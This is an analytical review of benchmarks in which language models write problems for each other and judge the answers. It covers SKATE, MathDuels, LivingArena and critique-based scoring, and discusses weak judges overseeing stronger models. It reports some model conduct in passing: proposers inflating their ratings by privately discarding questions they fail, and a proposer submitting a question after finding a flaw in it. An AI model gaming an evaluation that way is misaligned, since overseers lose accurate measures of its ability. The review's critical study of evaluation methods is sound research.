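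Puzzles got harder during a duel, but mostly near the beginning. Opponents failed 16% of valid puzzles in the first round and 25% in the sixth, after which the figure stayed between 22% and 26%. The rate at which proposers failed their own puzzles also rose, from 22.5% to about 30%, and then levelled off. Models seem to have read the record of the duel and become more ambitious. Some of the increase in opponents' failures could be a selection effect, though. If weaker proposers fail their own puzzles more often as the duel goes on, a larger share of the valid puzzles comes from stronger proposers. The earlier version of the tournament included a test with fixed solvers, in which GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 86.8% on the first puzzles of a duel to 77.4% on the tenth. That test keeps the solver constant but doesn't rule out selection among proposers.

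Running every pairing three times, with the same model going first, shows how reliable a single duel is. In 61% of the pairings, all three duels had the same result. In 18%, the same model won one duel and lost another. Results were most consistent at the two ends of the ranking. All three duels had the same result in 97% of GPT-4o's pairings and 88% of GPT-5.4's, but in only 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. One duel is enough to tell a very strong model from a very weak one, but it is weak evidence about which of two models in the middle is stronger.

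### Predicting what a program prints

SKATE uses *code-output prediction*, in which a model is given a program and must predict what it prints. An earlier test of this kind, CRUXEval (2024), consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). In the SKATE tournament, the models write the programs themselves.

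One example is a one-line program that prints the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143. A solver can do all the multiplications, or notice that 143 is 11 × 13, work out the remainders for 11 and 13 separately (1 and 7) and combine them to get 111. The correct answer comes from running the program in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. The proposer does not commit to an answer and does not need to know it.

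Solvers choose from a list of answers, so the proposer has to write nine wrong ones. The program must run without error, the wrong answers must be distinct, and the question must differ enough from every question the same proposer has set before. The proposer has three attempts per round to meet all these conditions, and it learns why each failed attempt was rejected.

Gould and colleagues measure that difference with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, and must exceed 0.336. They chose this threshold after examining 2,977 questions. The threshold groups together, for instance, two programs in which a function repeatedly calls itself and updates a shared variable.

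The rule would have stopped Fior from sending thirty undisguised versions of one cubic equation. His problems about a merchant and a broken tree might well have passed, since an embedding compares how questions read, and two programs that look quite different can depend on the same trick. Gould and colleagues report that the filter mostly removes fairly obvious near-duplicates and acknowledge that it cannot guarantee variety. If all the models share a blind spot, perhaps none of them will write a question about it.

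### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

Multiple choice brings its own noise. When Gould and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same question with different wrong options, or with the same options in a different order, its success rate changed considerably. So they ask each question many times. Each time the solver sees the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones, in random order. If it has been right in a fraction p of N attempts, the standard error of that fraction is

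√(p(1 − p)/N),

and the sampling stops once this falls below 0.05. A solver that is right half the time needs just over 100 attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 36.

The formula gives zero if the first batch of answers is all correct or all wrong, so sampling stops even if the batch was small. A solver that is usually right can then get a perfect score by luck. The comparison between solvers adds more noise. On each question, the model with the higher fraction of correct answers wins, unless the two fractions are within 0.05, which counts as a draw. On questions that two equally good solvers each get right about half the time, their fractions will differ by more than 0.05 in nearly half of cases. These accidental wins should roughly cancel out over a long game, but they make a short one less reliable.

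All the models answer every question, including their own, and the TrueSkill system converts the pairwise results into a rating with an uncertainty. The proposer's prompt describes a simpler game, with one point for a valid question and one for each correct answer. It also includes an instruction to aim for questions the proposer would answer correctly 60% to 80% of the time.

### The six-model game

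Gould and colleagues ran 50 rounds with six models, all long superseded. Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead with a rating of 30.7, on a scale where every model starts at 25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (25.7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7) and GPT-4o (24.1) were close together, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku came last at about 21.8. All the experiments together cost less than $500.

The two Sonnet models wrote questions that their rivals found progressively harder. Most of the six models also moved towards questions of a suitable difficulty for themselves, after starting with questions that were too easy or too hard. More information about the game did not help much. In a separate set of games with four models, the proposers saw anything from nothing to every earlier question with every model's score on it, and the final rankings hardly changed.

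Individual questions could reveal more than the ranking. On one question, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right every time, while the other four models were each right 5% of the time. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so those four models were evidently making a definite mistake about what the program does, which is more useful to know than that they were unsure.

### Weak proposers and strong solvers

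If weak models can write questions that separate strong ones, people may be able to use systems they understand fairly well to compare systems they do not. Gould and colleagues tested this by having the four weaker models play a game among themselves, then giving the resulting questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The questions separated the two stronger models, and the ranking stayed much the same after those two joined the game and added their own questions.

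Because the sandbox runs the program, a weak model can write one it cannot follow, just as anyone can type a long multiplication into a calculator. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest case, since it wrote no question that it could answer more than 55% of the time. Its questions still had correct answers, so other models could be scored on them.

In *The Token Games*, models did not have that help. GPT-4o had to solve any puzzle it set, and in 714 turns as proposer it stumped an opponent once. Haiku 4.5 did so 13 times. Henniger and Poesia also gave the valid puzzles to three other solvers. On Haiku's puzzles, Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-5.4 Nano both scored 98% and Grok 4 Fast scored 92%. On GPT-5.4's puzzles, the same three scored 35%, 33% and 2%. Grok came last on both sets, but the puzzles from Haiku, the weaker proposer, showed the gap far less clearly.

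The SKATE result is also modest. It concerns only two strong models, so a random guess at their order would be right half the time, and one of them was barely ahead of the best "weak" model in the full game. The result shows that a proposer can be somewhat weaker than the solvers it separates. It is unclear whether the gap can be large, because a weak proposer still has to set questions at the right difficulty and cannot gauge that difficulty by trying them itself.

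### Questions that favour their writer

A proposer might also write questions that suit its own strengths. Gould and colleagues tested for this by comparing how far each model outscored the others on each proposer's questions. They then kept only the questions that the proposer had answered correctly more than 55% of the time, to simulate a proposer that tests its questions before posing them. After this filtering, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet 4 all did best relative to the other models on their own questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had no questions left.

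This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter would produce much the same pattern even if the models didn't know their own strengths. Suppose each model can answer a random half of all questions. If we keep only the questions that the proposer can answer, the proposer will score 100% on them and its rivals will still score 50%. A better test would keep only the questions that GPT-4o can answer, whoever wrote them, and check whether its lead is larger on its own questions than on Gemini's.

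The practical worry remains, though, because a proposer that can try out its questions in private can discard the ones it fails, even if it has no insight into itself. If its answers to its own questions count towards its rating, as they do in SKATE, this raises its rating. *The Token Games* requires proposers to solve their own puzzles but gives them no credit for it, which removes this particular advantage.

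### What execution buys and what it costs

Both schemes reach a verdict by running code, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. No judge has to be as capable as the contestants, anyone can repeat the check, and a solver gets credit for a correct answer that the proposer did not anticipate. GLM-5.2 once solved a puzzle with a program designed quite differently from its opponent's intended solution, and the checker accepted it.

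The same computer that checks the answer can often find it. Gould and colleagues concede that a model able to run code solves their tasks trivially. In *Codoku*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this a general objection to output prediction, since models now commonly work as agents with programming tools. The task is still hard if testers withhold the tools. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, was tested on the same programs with different inputs. It predicted the final output correctly in 93% of cases when the inputs gave short runs and in 77% when they gave longer ones. The longer runs differed in other ways too, such as the size of the numbers involved. But a proposer who wants a harder question can plainly get one by making a loop run longer, and a test full of such questions would mostly measure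 whether a model can work through many routine steps without losing track.

Puzzles that ask for an input are harder to solve just by running code, because running the function only checks a guess. But a solver can still use brute force unless there are too many inputs to try. An ordinary computer can test every candidate for DeepSeek's small RSA puzzle in about a second. *The Token Games* may even allow this without tools, since it accepts a Python expression as an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 once gave a one-line computation instead of a number as its sample solution, and a solver could presumably submit a one-line search for the checker to run.

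Li and colleagues designed puzzles for solvers that can use any tool. A generator writes a complete program and blanks out parts of it. The solver has to fill the gaps so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. A toy example with eight gaps has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid, and the number of possible fillings grows exponentially with the number of gaps. Five leading models worked as coding agents on 300 full-sized puzzles, with up to an hour and $15 per puzzle. The best model solved 77% of the small puzzles, and no model solved more than 54% of the large ones. No model wrote these puzzles, but the results show that a task can remain difficult for a solver that can run code and check its guesses.

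The other drawback is that every problem has to be written as code. Gould and colleagues point out that this covers more than programming, and give examples from chess, logic and the colouring of maps and networks. However, when the models in their experiments chose their own problems, they stuck to algorithms and the quirks of Python. Formal proofs and programs that must pass a set of tests would widen the range further, but even a mathematics problem in ordinary words, with a single number as its answer, can fall outside it. A program can detect that the proposer's and solver's numbers differ, but it cannot determine which is right unless someone has also turned the problem into code.

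## Challenges that other models must check

*MathDuels* gives that decision to another language model, the *verifier*, which must also detect problems that have no single answer. A verifier can in principle judge problems in any subject that models can write about, but the results are then only as reliable as its judgments.

### How MathDuels writes and checks a problem

Xu and colleagues have each model write its problems in three stages:

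1. The model receives a field of mathematics and writes instructions for composing a hard problem in it.
2. It receives its own instructions back and writes a problem, with a single mathematical expression as the committed answer.
3. It rewrites the problem, once or several times, to make it harder.

Every other model then attempts the problem and returns an answer with its reasoning. A program checks whether each answer equals the committed one, treating √2/2 and 1/√2 as the same number. The verifier is used only if some answer differs. It receives the problem, the committed answer, and each distinct answer from the solvers with its reasoning. If it finds that the problem has no unique solution, the problem is discarded. Otherwise, the verifier picks the correct answer from the candidates, and its choice replaces the proposer's answer.

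Kimi K2.5, for example, generated a problem about how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11, and supplied 199 as the answer. On a clock face, the condition means any two chosen hours are at least three apart. There is 1 such set with no hours, 12 with one hour, 42 with two, 40 with three and 3 with four, for a total of 98. Most of the solvers got 98, and the verifier replaced Kimi's answer. In *The Token Games*, Kimi would have lost the round. *MathDuels* keeps the problem, because a sound question can still test the solvers, but limits how much it can add to the proposer's rating.

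A program could have settled Kimi's problem by trying all 4,096 subsets, but some problems are harder to check that way. DeepSeek V3.2 set a problem about the size of integrals and gave 1/π as the answer, which was wrong. Fifteen of the seventeen models that attempted the problem got it right. However, the verifier can only choose among the answers it is given, so it cannot find the right answer if every model got the problem wrong.

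Programs that compare expressions also make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting or notation. The rate of wrongly rejected answers is probably lower in *MathDuels*, where every answer is a single expression. If the program rejected 10% of right answers at random, all 18 solvers would be marked correct on only 15% of the problems they all answered correctly. In fact, all 18 were marked correct on 39% of the whole pool.

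### The problem pool

The tournament had 19 entrants, with some models entered at both a high and a low reasoning setting. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six fields of mathematics, for a total of 570. The verifier excluded 11, which left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts.

About 39% of the valid problems were solved by every solver, so they did not help distinguish between the solvers. Discrete mathematics was the hardest field, with an average success rate of 82.5%, and probability and statistics was the easiest, with 92.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved 62.9% of the time on average. One was to count the groups of order 2024 (a group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries) whose elements of odd order all lie in the commutator subgroup. Fewer than half of the models found the answer, 15. Grok 4.20, by contrast, set a problem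 about number fields that a textbook formula reduces to multiplying 3 by 6, and every solver got it right.

Xu and colleagues tested what each stage of writing contributes. They had the four strongest proposers write problems using one, two or all three stages, and counted the solvers' errors.

| Stages used | Errors in 432 attempts | Error rate | Error rate when solvers could run code |
|---|---|---|---|
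| Writing the problem directly | 22 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Writing instructions first | 41 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Instructions, then rewriting to make it harder | 108 | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Running code helps only a little with these problems, whereas it would make SKATE's output predictions trivial. The rise in errors is good evidence of greater difficulty only if the verifier catches the flaws that rewriting introduces. Models will also give wrong answers to a problem that has become subtly ambiguous, and if the verifier misses the ambiguity, the problem will be counted as hard.

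Xu and colleagues also argue that the pool of problems gets harder as better models join. They tested this with the three models that were the best solvers before the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, joined. At least one of the three failed to solve 27.6% of the newcomers' problems, against 8.0% of everyone else's, a ratio of 3.4. The 27.6% is based on 275 problems. Two models writing 30 each would have produced only 60, so the count presumably includes problems from other runs. The comparison also slightly favours the newcomers, because the three earlier leaders wrote some of the other problems and could not attempt their own. Neither issue seems large enough to explain a threefold difference.

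### When the verifier is also a contestant

GPT-5.4 was one of the newcomers, the best solver in the tournament and, at its high reasoning setting, the verifier. If it gives a wrong answer as a proposer, it may well repeat the mistake as the verifier, and solvers that were right will then count as defeated. It can also repeat a mistake when it checks an answer that it gave as a solver.

Repeated mistakes seem a bigger danger here than favouritism. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judge other models' answers more accurately on questions they answer correctly themselves, though this may be partly because those questions are easier. Leniency towards models from the same family is less consistent. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 judged steps in program proofs, and all three were slightly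 stricter with outputs from their own family than with others.

Xu and colleagues tested their verifier by having Gemini 3.1 Pro redo its work on 414 problems. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases, and they chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They gave conflicting answers on two problems. Xu and colleagues worked through both by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once. Taking the majority answer from three attempts by each verifier corrected both errors. The researchers conclude that the verdicts don't depend on one model's peculiarities and that using the other verifier would hardly change the rankings.

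The agreement on answers is good evidence against favouritism. There was no reason to expect Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4's closest rival, to repeat its mistakes, yet it chose differently only twice. The agreement on exclusions is much weaker evidence. The two models disagreed on 2.5% of the 414 problems, or about 10, and GPT-5.4 excluded only 11 problems in the whole tournament. If all 11 were among the 414, a verifier that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 97.3% of the time. The two models may have excluded mostly the same problems or almost entirely different ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar effect across 21 models acting as judges, whose raw agreement overstated their agreement beyond chance by 33 to 41 percentage points.

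Neither figure measures how often both verifiers were wrong together, since Xu and colleagues report checking by hand only the two problems with conflicting answers. The 2% exclusion rate looks low beside the 42% of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had to correct or remove, though the two figures are not directly comparable. FrontierMath's problems are far harder to write, and the *MathDuels* verifier could correct an answer without excluding the problem. Still, it would be surprising if models wrote problems this hard with so few flaws.

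Models do share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

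That result probably overstates the problem for mathematics. With three possible labels, two judges who are both wrong will often pick the same one, and many of Kohli's sentences divided the human annotators too. A problem whose answer is a number such as 98 has countless possible wrong answers, so two solvers who are both wrong will seldom give the same one unless something in the problem leads them to the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports this view. It used agreement between models to select answers to reasoning problems, and the agreement remained informative when the jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

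An error that every solver shares with the proposer never reaches the verifier. It does little harm to the ranking, because every solver gets the same credit. The ranking suffers more when one solver is right but the proposer and the other solvers all give the same wrong answer. The verifier is then called in, and if it also accepts the wrong answer, the solver that was right is the only one marked as failing. This is more likely when one model is well ahead of the rest, including the verifier, which is when people would most want the tournament to show its lead.

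### LivingArena

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, have judges check each question before anyone attempts it, and use only judges that do not compete. They also let a proposer aim at one particular opponent. Two models play ten rounds with one of them as the proposer and ten with the roles reversed. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees its earlier questions, the opponent's replies and the judges' verdicts. It looks for a weakness and writes a new question, a derivation that others can check and a committed answer.
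2. Three judges independently decide whether the question is clear and the committed answer correct. A single vote against it is enough to reject the question.
3. If all three approve, the opponent answers without seeing the derivation or the committed answer.
4. The judges compare the reply with the committed answer, and the majority decides whether it is right.

The proposer loses a point if its question is rejected. If the question is accepted, a correct answer earns the solver a point and a wrong one earns the proposer a point. Except in the last two rounds, the proposer's third success in the same subject area earns only half a point and each later one a fifth, to encourage a broad search. The solver is instructed to hide uncertainty and answer decisively even when guessing, so that the proposer learns less about its weak spots.

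The penalty for rejected questions is weaker than it looks. The model with more points over both halves wins the game, so only the difference between the two totals matters. A rejected question takes a point from the proposer and a correct reply gives the opponent one, so both leave the proposer one point worse off relative to its opponent. A model playing only to win therefore loses nothing by replacing a question that its opponent would certainly answer correctly with a speculative one that the judges may well reject. The penalty has its full effect only on the separate score that Chen and colleagues report for each model as a proposer.

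Ten models played 3,600 rounds, 360 each as the proposer. The judges rejected 8.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions, the lowest share, and 30.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's, the highest, though Claude answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly. GPT-5.5 was the most successful proposer. It stumped its opponents in 23.1% of rounds and had 9.7% of its questions rejected. Only GPT-5.5 and the two strongest Gemini models had a positive average score as proposers. The other seven would have scored higher by asking trivial questions that were certain to pass.

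Chen and colleagues found rejected questions with calculations that contradicted the committed answer, and others with programs whose output depended on an unstated software version. Sometimes a proposer found a flaw while checking its work, corrected its reasoning and submitted the original question anyway. In separate single-subject tournaments, the judges rejected 39.6% of logic questions but only 14.4% of humanities and social science questions. The humanities and social science questions stumped opponents just 1.4% of the time.

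### Do exposed weaknesses recur?

Proposers responded to their opponents' answers, staying in the same subject area for the next question 20.2% of the time after stumping an opponent, compared with 4.0% after a correct reply. To test whether proposers had found a lasting weakness or just one hard question, Chen and colleagues noted the subjects in which a model failed during the first two of each pair's four games, then counted its failures on new questions in the last two.

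| Who wrote the later questions | Failure rate where the model had failed before | Failure rate where it had not |
|---|---|---|
| The same proposer | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| A different proposer | 18.3% | 3.6% |

The results for a different proposer are more informative because they rule out the possibility that one proposer kept reusing the same trick. Failures in *LivingArena* evidently reflect lasting weaknesses in the solver.

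These results don't show that the weakness is specific to a subject. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 98.6% of the questions it received, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 64.7%. A failure in the first half is therefore much more likely to come from a model like Flash-Lite, which will also fail more often in the second half, whatever the subject. It would be better to compare a model's later failure rate in the subjects where it failed earlier with its own rate in other subjects. The same judges also graded both halves, so if they were consistently wrong about some topic, their mistake would look like a recurring weakness in the solver.

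### When the contestants are stronger than the judges

The judges in the main tournament were Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2. Chen and colleagues later ran a larger tournament with 18 models and five judges, in which these three finished 7th, 15th and 6th, respectively, and GPT-5.5 came second. So every question that GPT-5.5 wrote in the main tournament needed approval from a considerably weaker model, which was instructed to reject a question when in doubt.

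A judge that cannot follow a valid question may reject it, and this mistake hurts strong proposers most. Rejecting a question that would have stumped the opponent turns the proposer's one-point gain into a one-point loss, while rejecting one that the opponent would have answered correctly doesn't change who wins the game.

Grading the replies, the final step, is probably safe as long as the committed answer is right. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had cheap and expensive models grade the same answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Given the official answer, the cheap models gave practically the same scores as the expensive ones. When Lin removed the official answer, the judges' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. A *LivingArena*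 judge checking a new question is in much the same position as Lin's judges without the official answer, because the proposer supplies an answer but the judge has to decide whether it is true.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On harder problems their own answer is more often wrong, so they reject more correct solutions. In 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the judge had compared the solution with a wrong answer of its own.

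A model checking solutions is more likely to make the opposite error, accepting a wrong solution, when the solver is stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while a strong model makes one early mistake and then reasons consistently from it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models and also found that stronger models' justifications for wrong answers were harder to recognize as flawed.

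These experiments used older models, but newer ones show similar failures. In a sample from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 to ARC's visual puzzles. It accepted about half of the wrong ones and rejected fewer than 3% of the right ones. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted about a fifth of the wrong solutions. If this carries over to *LivingArena*, accepting flawed questions may be a bigger problem than rejecting valid ones.

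The derivation that accompanies each question could make this worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges on a small model's answers to factual questions, only 23% of which were correct. GLM-4 32B accepted 70% of the answers when it saw them alone and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o, a stronger judge on this test, accepted 44% without the reasoning and 41% with it. Verifiers in *MathDuels* also read the solvers' reasoning, but a verifier as capable as GPT-5.4 is presumably harder to sway.

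Requiring three judges to approve each question lets through fewer flawed questions but rejects more valid ones. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of valid questions and wrongly accepts 30% of flawed ones. If the judges err independently, the three together reject 27% of the valid questions and accept fewer than 3% of the flawed ones. If they always make the same mistakes, they behave like a single judge, rejecting 10% and accepting 30%. With the correlation that Kohli measured, three judges would provide about 1.7 independent votes, so they would accept more flawed questions than three independent judges would.

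*LivingArena* reports figures that limit how much harm the wrongful rejections could have done. The two best proposers had unusually few rejections, which would be surprising if the judges routinely rejected questions they could not follow. Even if all of GPT-5.5's rejected questions were valid and would have stumped its opponent, its success rate would rise only from 23% to 33%. But proposers saw the verdicts and could adapt to them. A model that learns to ask only what MiniMax M2.7 can verify will have few rejections, and its questions will measure its opponents only up to the level that MiniMax can check.

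There is also evidence that judges can be less able than the models they judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving. The two shares would have been equal for a model that approved every step, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected some proofs that human annotators had marked as correct, and most of these rejections identified serious errors that the annotators had missed. Smaller models often rejected sound proofs because they had misunderstood them.

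*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 flagged faulty questions with 98% precision in a sample of GSM8K's grade-school problems. This is encouraging for easy questions, but o1 could solve nearly all of them, and over 90% of the faults were in the automatic grading, not in the questions or answer key.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the judges' decisions don't establish that a question or a grade is correct, that all three judges could make the same error, and that they have not yet done a systematic audit with experts or software tools. The ranking hardly changed when they fixed the subjects or gave proposers less strategic advice, but the same kind of judging produced all of those rankings. An audit could start with the roughly 64 questions by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that the judges rejected, since valid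 questions that were too hard for the judges are most likely to be among them.

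## Accepting answers until a critic proves them wrong

A judge who cannot tell whether a whole answer is right may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Confirming a fifty-page proof means following every step, but checking whether one line follows from the line before may take only those two lines and a definition. Marro and colleagues use this difference in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method that has no answer key and counts an answer as correct unless a critic shows that something in it is wrong. They designed it for the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer write or grade the hardest questions themselves.

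### Witnesses

A *witness* is evidence that proves an answer wrong and that someone can check against a short excerpt of the answer. Suppose a proposer asks how many whole numbers n from 2 to 1000 divide 2ⁿ − 2. A solver states the lemma that n divides 2ⁿ − 2 exactly when n is prime. There are 168 primes up to 1000, so the solver answers 168.

Half of the lemma is a theorem of Fermat's, since every prime n does divide 2ⁿ − 2. The other half is false, and a critic can refute it with the number 341:

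- 341 = 11 × 31, so 341 is not prime.
- 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341.
- 2³⁴⁰ is (2¹⁰)³⁴, so it also leaves remainder 1, and 2³⁴¹ leaves remainder 2. Therefore 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2.

Anyone who can do long division can check this. Neither the critic nor the judge needs to know the correct answer, which is 171 (the other two exceptions are 561 and 645). If the question had stopped at 300, the solver's method would have given the right number, 62, but the critic could still have won by refuting the lemma. *MathDuels* compares only final answers, so the solver would have received full credit there for answering 62.

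A critic can make three kinds of claim:

- An *incorrectness* claim identifies a specific error, as above.
- An *ill-posedness* claim identifies a fault in the question. If the proposer had asked about "numbers up to 1000" without saying where to start, the answer would depend on whether 1 counts, since 1 divides 2¹ − 2 = 0.
- An *obscurity* claim identifies a gap that makes the answer impossible to check with reasonable effort. A solver who wrote only "171, by computer search" would be right and could still lose.

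Without obscurity claims, a solver's safest strategy would be to write as little as possible, because a critic cannot refute a step the solver leaves out. However, allowing these claims means that some correct answers lose.

An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic's claim that it is incorrect or obscure survives checking. This depends on the critics, the verifier (the person or panel that checks the claims) and the budget, which limits how much effort they can put in. A stronger critic may refute an answer that a weaker one let through. Marro and colleagues require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds a false claim. If it is, an upheld incorrectness claim proves that the answer contains an error, but an answer that survives may still contain one that nobody found.

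### One episode

1. The proposer writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack either of them, and a single upheld claim removes the question.
2. The solver answers the question or declares failure. If it declares failure, the proposer wins.
3. The proposer reads the answer and either accepts it, in which case the solver wins, or attacks it with a specific claim.
4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
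5. All the models not involved in the episode vote on the claim. A unanimous verdict stands. If they disagree, a person decides.

In one real dispute, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, the solver took the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues and called it the trace norm. The critic replied that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, while the trace norm is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is about 1.28 and the trace norm is infinite. The solver conceded, and five of the six judges upheld the critic's claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted to reject it, although it had concluded in its written reasoning that the critique was valid, so the claim went to a person.

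Most of the judges mentioned the concession in their reasons, and under their instructions, a concession counted as confirmation. This makes judging easier than checking a witness, but a solver with a sound answer can lose by conceding to a mistaken critique. A solver with a flawed answer can also win if the critic describes the wrong error, because the judges then reject the critic's claim.

The solver wins whether the proposer accepts its answer or attacks it and fails, so a proposer has the best chance of winning if it attacks every answer. In the experiment, however, proposers accepted about two thirds of the answers, presumably because they were prompted to verify answers, with no mention of winning.

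### The eight-model experiment

Marro and colleagues tested four strong models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) and four weaker ones (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total, for the other seven to attempt.

| Outcome | Pairs of question and solver |
|---|---|
| The question failed the first stage | 567 |
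| The solver gave no answer | 78 |
| The proposer accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The proposer attacked the answer | 618 |
| Total | 2,464 |

The first stage removed 81 questions, or 23%, even though proposers had up to five attempts at each. The four strong models produced a valid question in every area, while Phi-4 did so in 15 areas and GPT-3.5 in only 8. When the panels were unanimous, they upheld 566 challenges to solvers' answers and rejected 10.

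People ruled on 44 claims about solvers' answers, under 2% of all pairs, and on 17 claims about questions or proposers' own answers. Including trial runs and earlier attempts at questions, they decided 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. Checking a witness still takes an expert some time, though it may be much easier than grading a whole proof.

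The ratings were stable. Marro and colleagues fitted them to four fifths of the questions and correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the remaining fifth, compared with 65% for always predicting that the solver wins. Much of that improvement comes from the large gap between the four strong models and the four weaker ones. Predicting that the strong models always win as solvers and the weaker ones always lose would be right about 80% of the time. Changing the prompts also had little effect on the ranking.

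### Weaker models as adjudicators

Marro and colleagues then had each of the eight models replace the human adjudicators. The solver ranking either stayed the same or had two neighbouring models swap places. With GPT-3.5 as the adjudicator, the ranking did not change. On their project page, they conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can correctly benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

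The experiment supports this only weakly. People had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes behind the ranking, so replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking. The unanimous votes are better evidence, because nearly every panel included several weak models and the panels still agreed on 93% of the attacks. But about 96% of the attacks succeeded in the end, so a judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have done very well.

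A later check has a similar weakness. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as a stand-in for the truth. It judged 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts as a critic. Across all eight models, agreement with their verdicts ranged from 88% to 96%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the F1 scores published with these rates, which reflect both false alarms and missed errors, are almost exactly what they would be if the sample contained no sound answers that the critic had rightly accepted. The rates therefore seem to show mainly that most attacks were justified, and they do not show that GPT-3.5 could tell a sound answer from a flawed one.

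The main difficulty for the project page's argument is that a weak adjudicator needs someone else to find the errors it rules on. People may well be able to follow a refutation of a superhuman model's proof, but they still need a critic who can produce that refutation.

### Errors that no critic finds

If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if no critic has refuted either. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions in 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers, and it found them in 160 pairs, or 4%. The rate was 15% to 18% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% in pairs from two strong models. They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers go unrefuted as models improve.

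This test misses some errors. Two models can make the same mistake, and many of the questions asked for a proof of a given statement, so a flawed proof reaches the same conclusion as a correct one. Other figures from the experiment suggest that contradictions reveal only some of the wrong answers. At least 152 of Llama 4 Maverick's answers to the 271 admitted questions (56%) survived, but GPT-5.4 judged only 44.5% of Llama's answers correct. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of Llama's surviving answers were wrong, but only about 6% contradicted the answer of any given strong model.

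One reason may be that only the proposer can challenge a solver's answer, although every model can challenge the proposer's. If a weak proposer misses an error, the solver wins, just as it would if it had answered an easy question correctly. Marro and colleagues considered rating models separately as critics, but they could not tell from the outcomes whether a solver had won because the question was easy or because the proposer had missed an error. Their proposer rating therefore reflects both how well a model writes hard questions and how well it catches errors.

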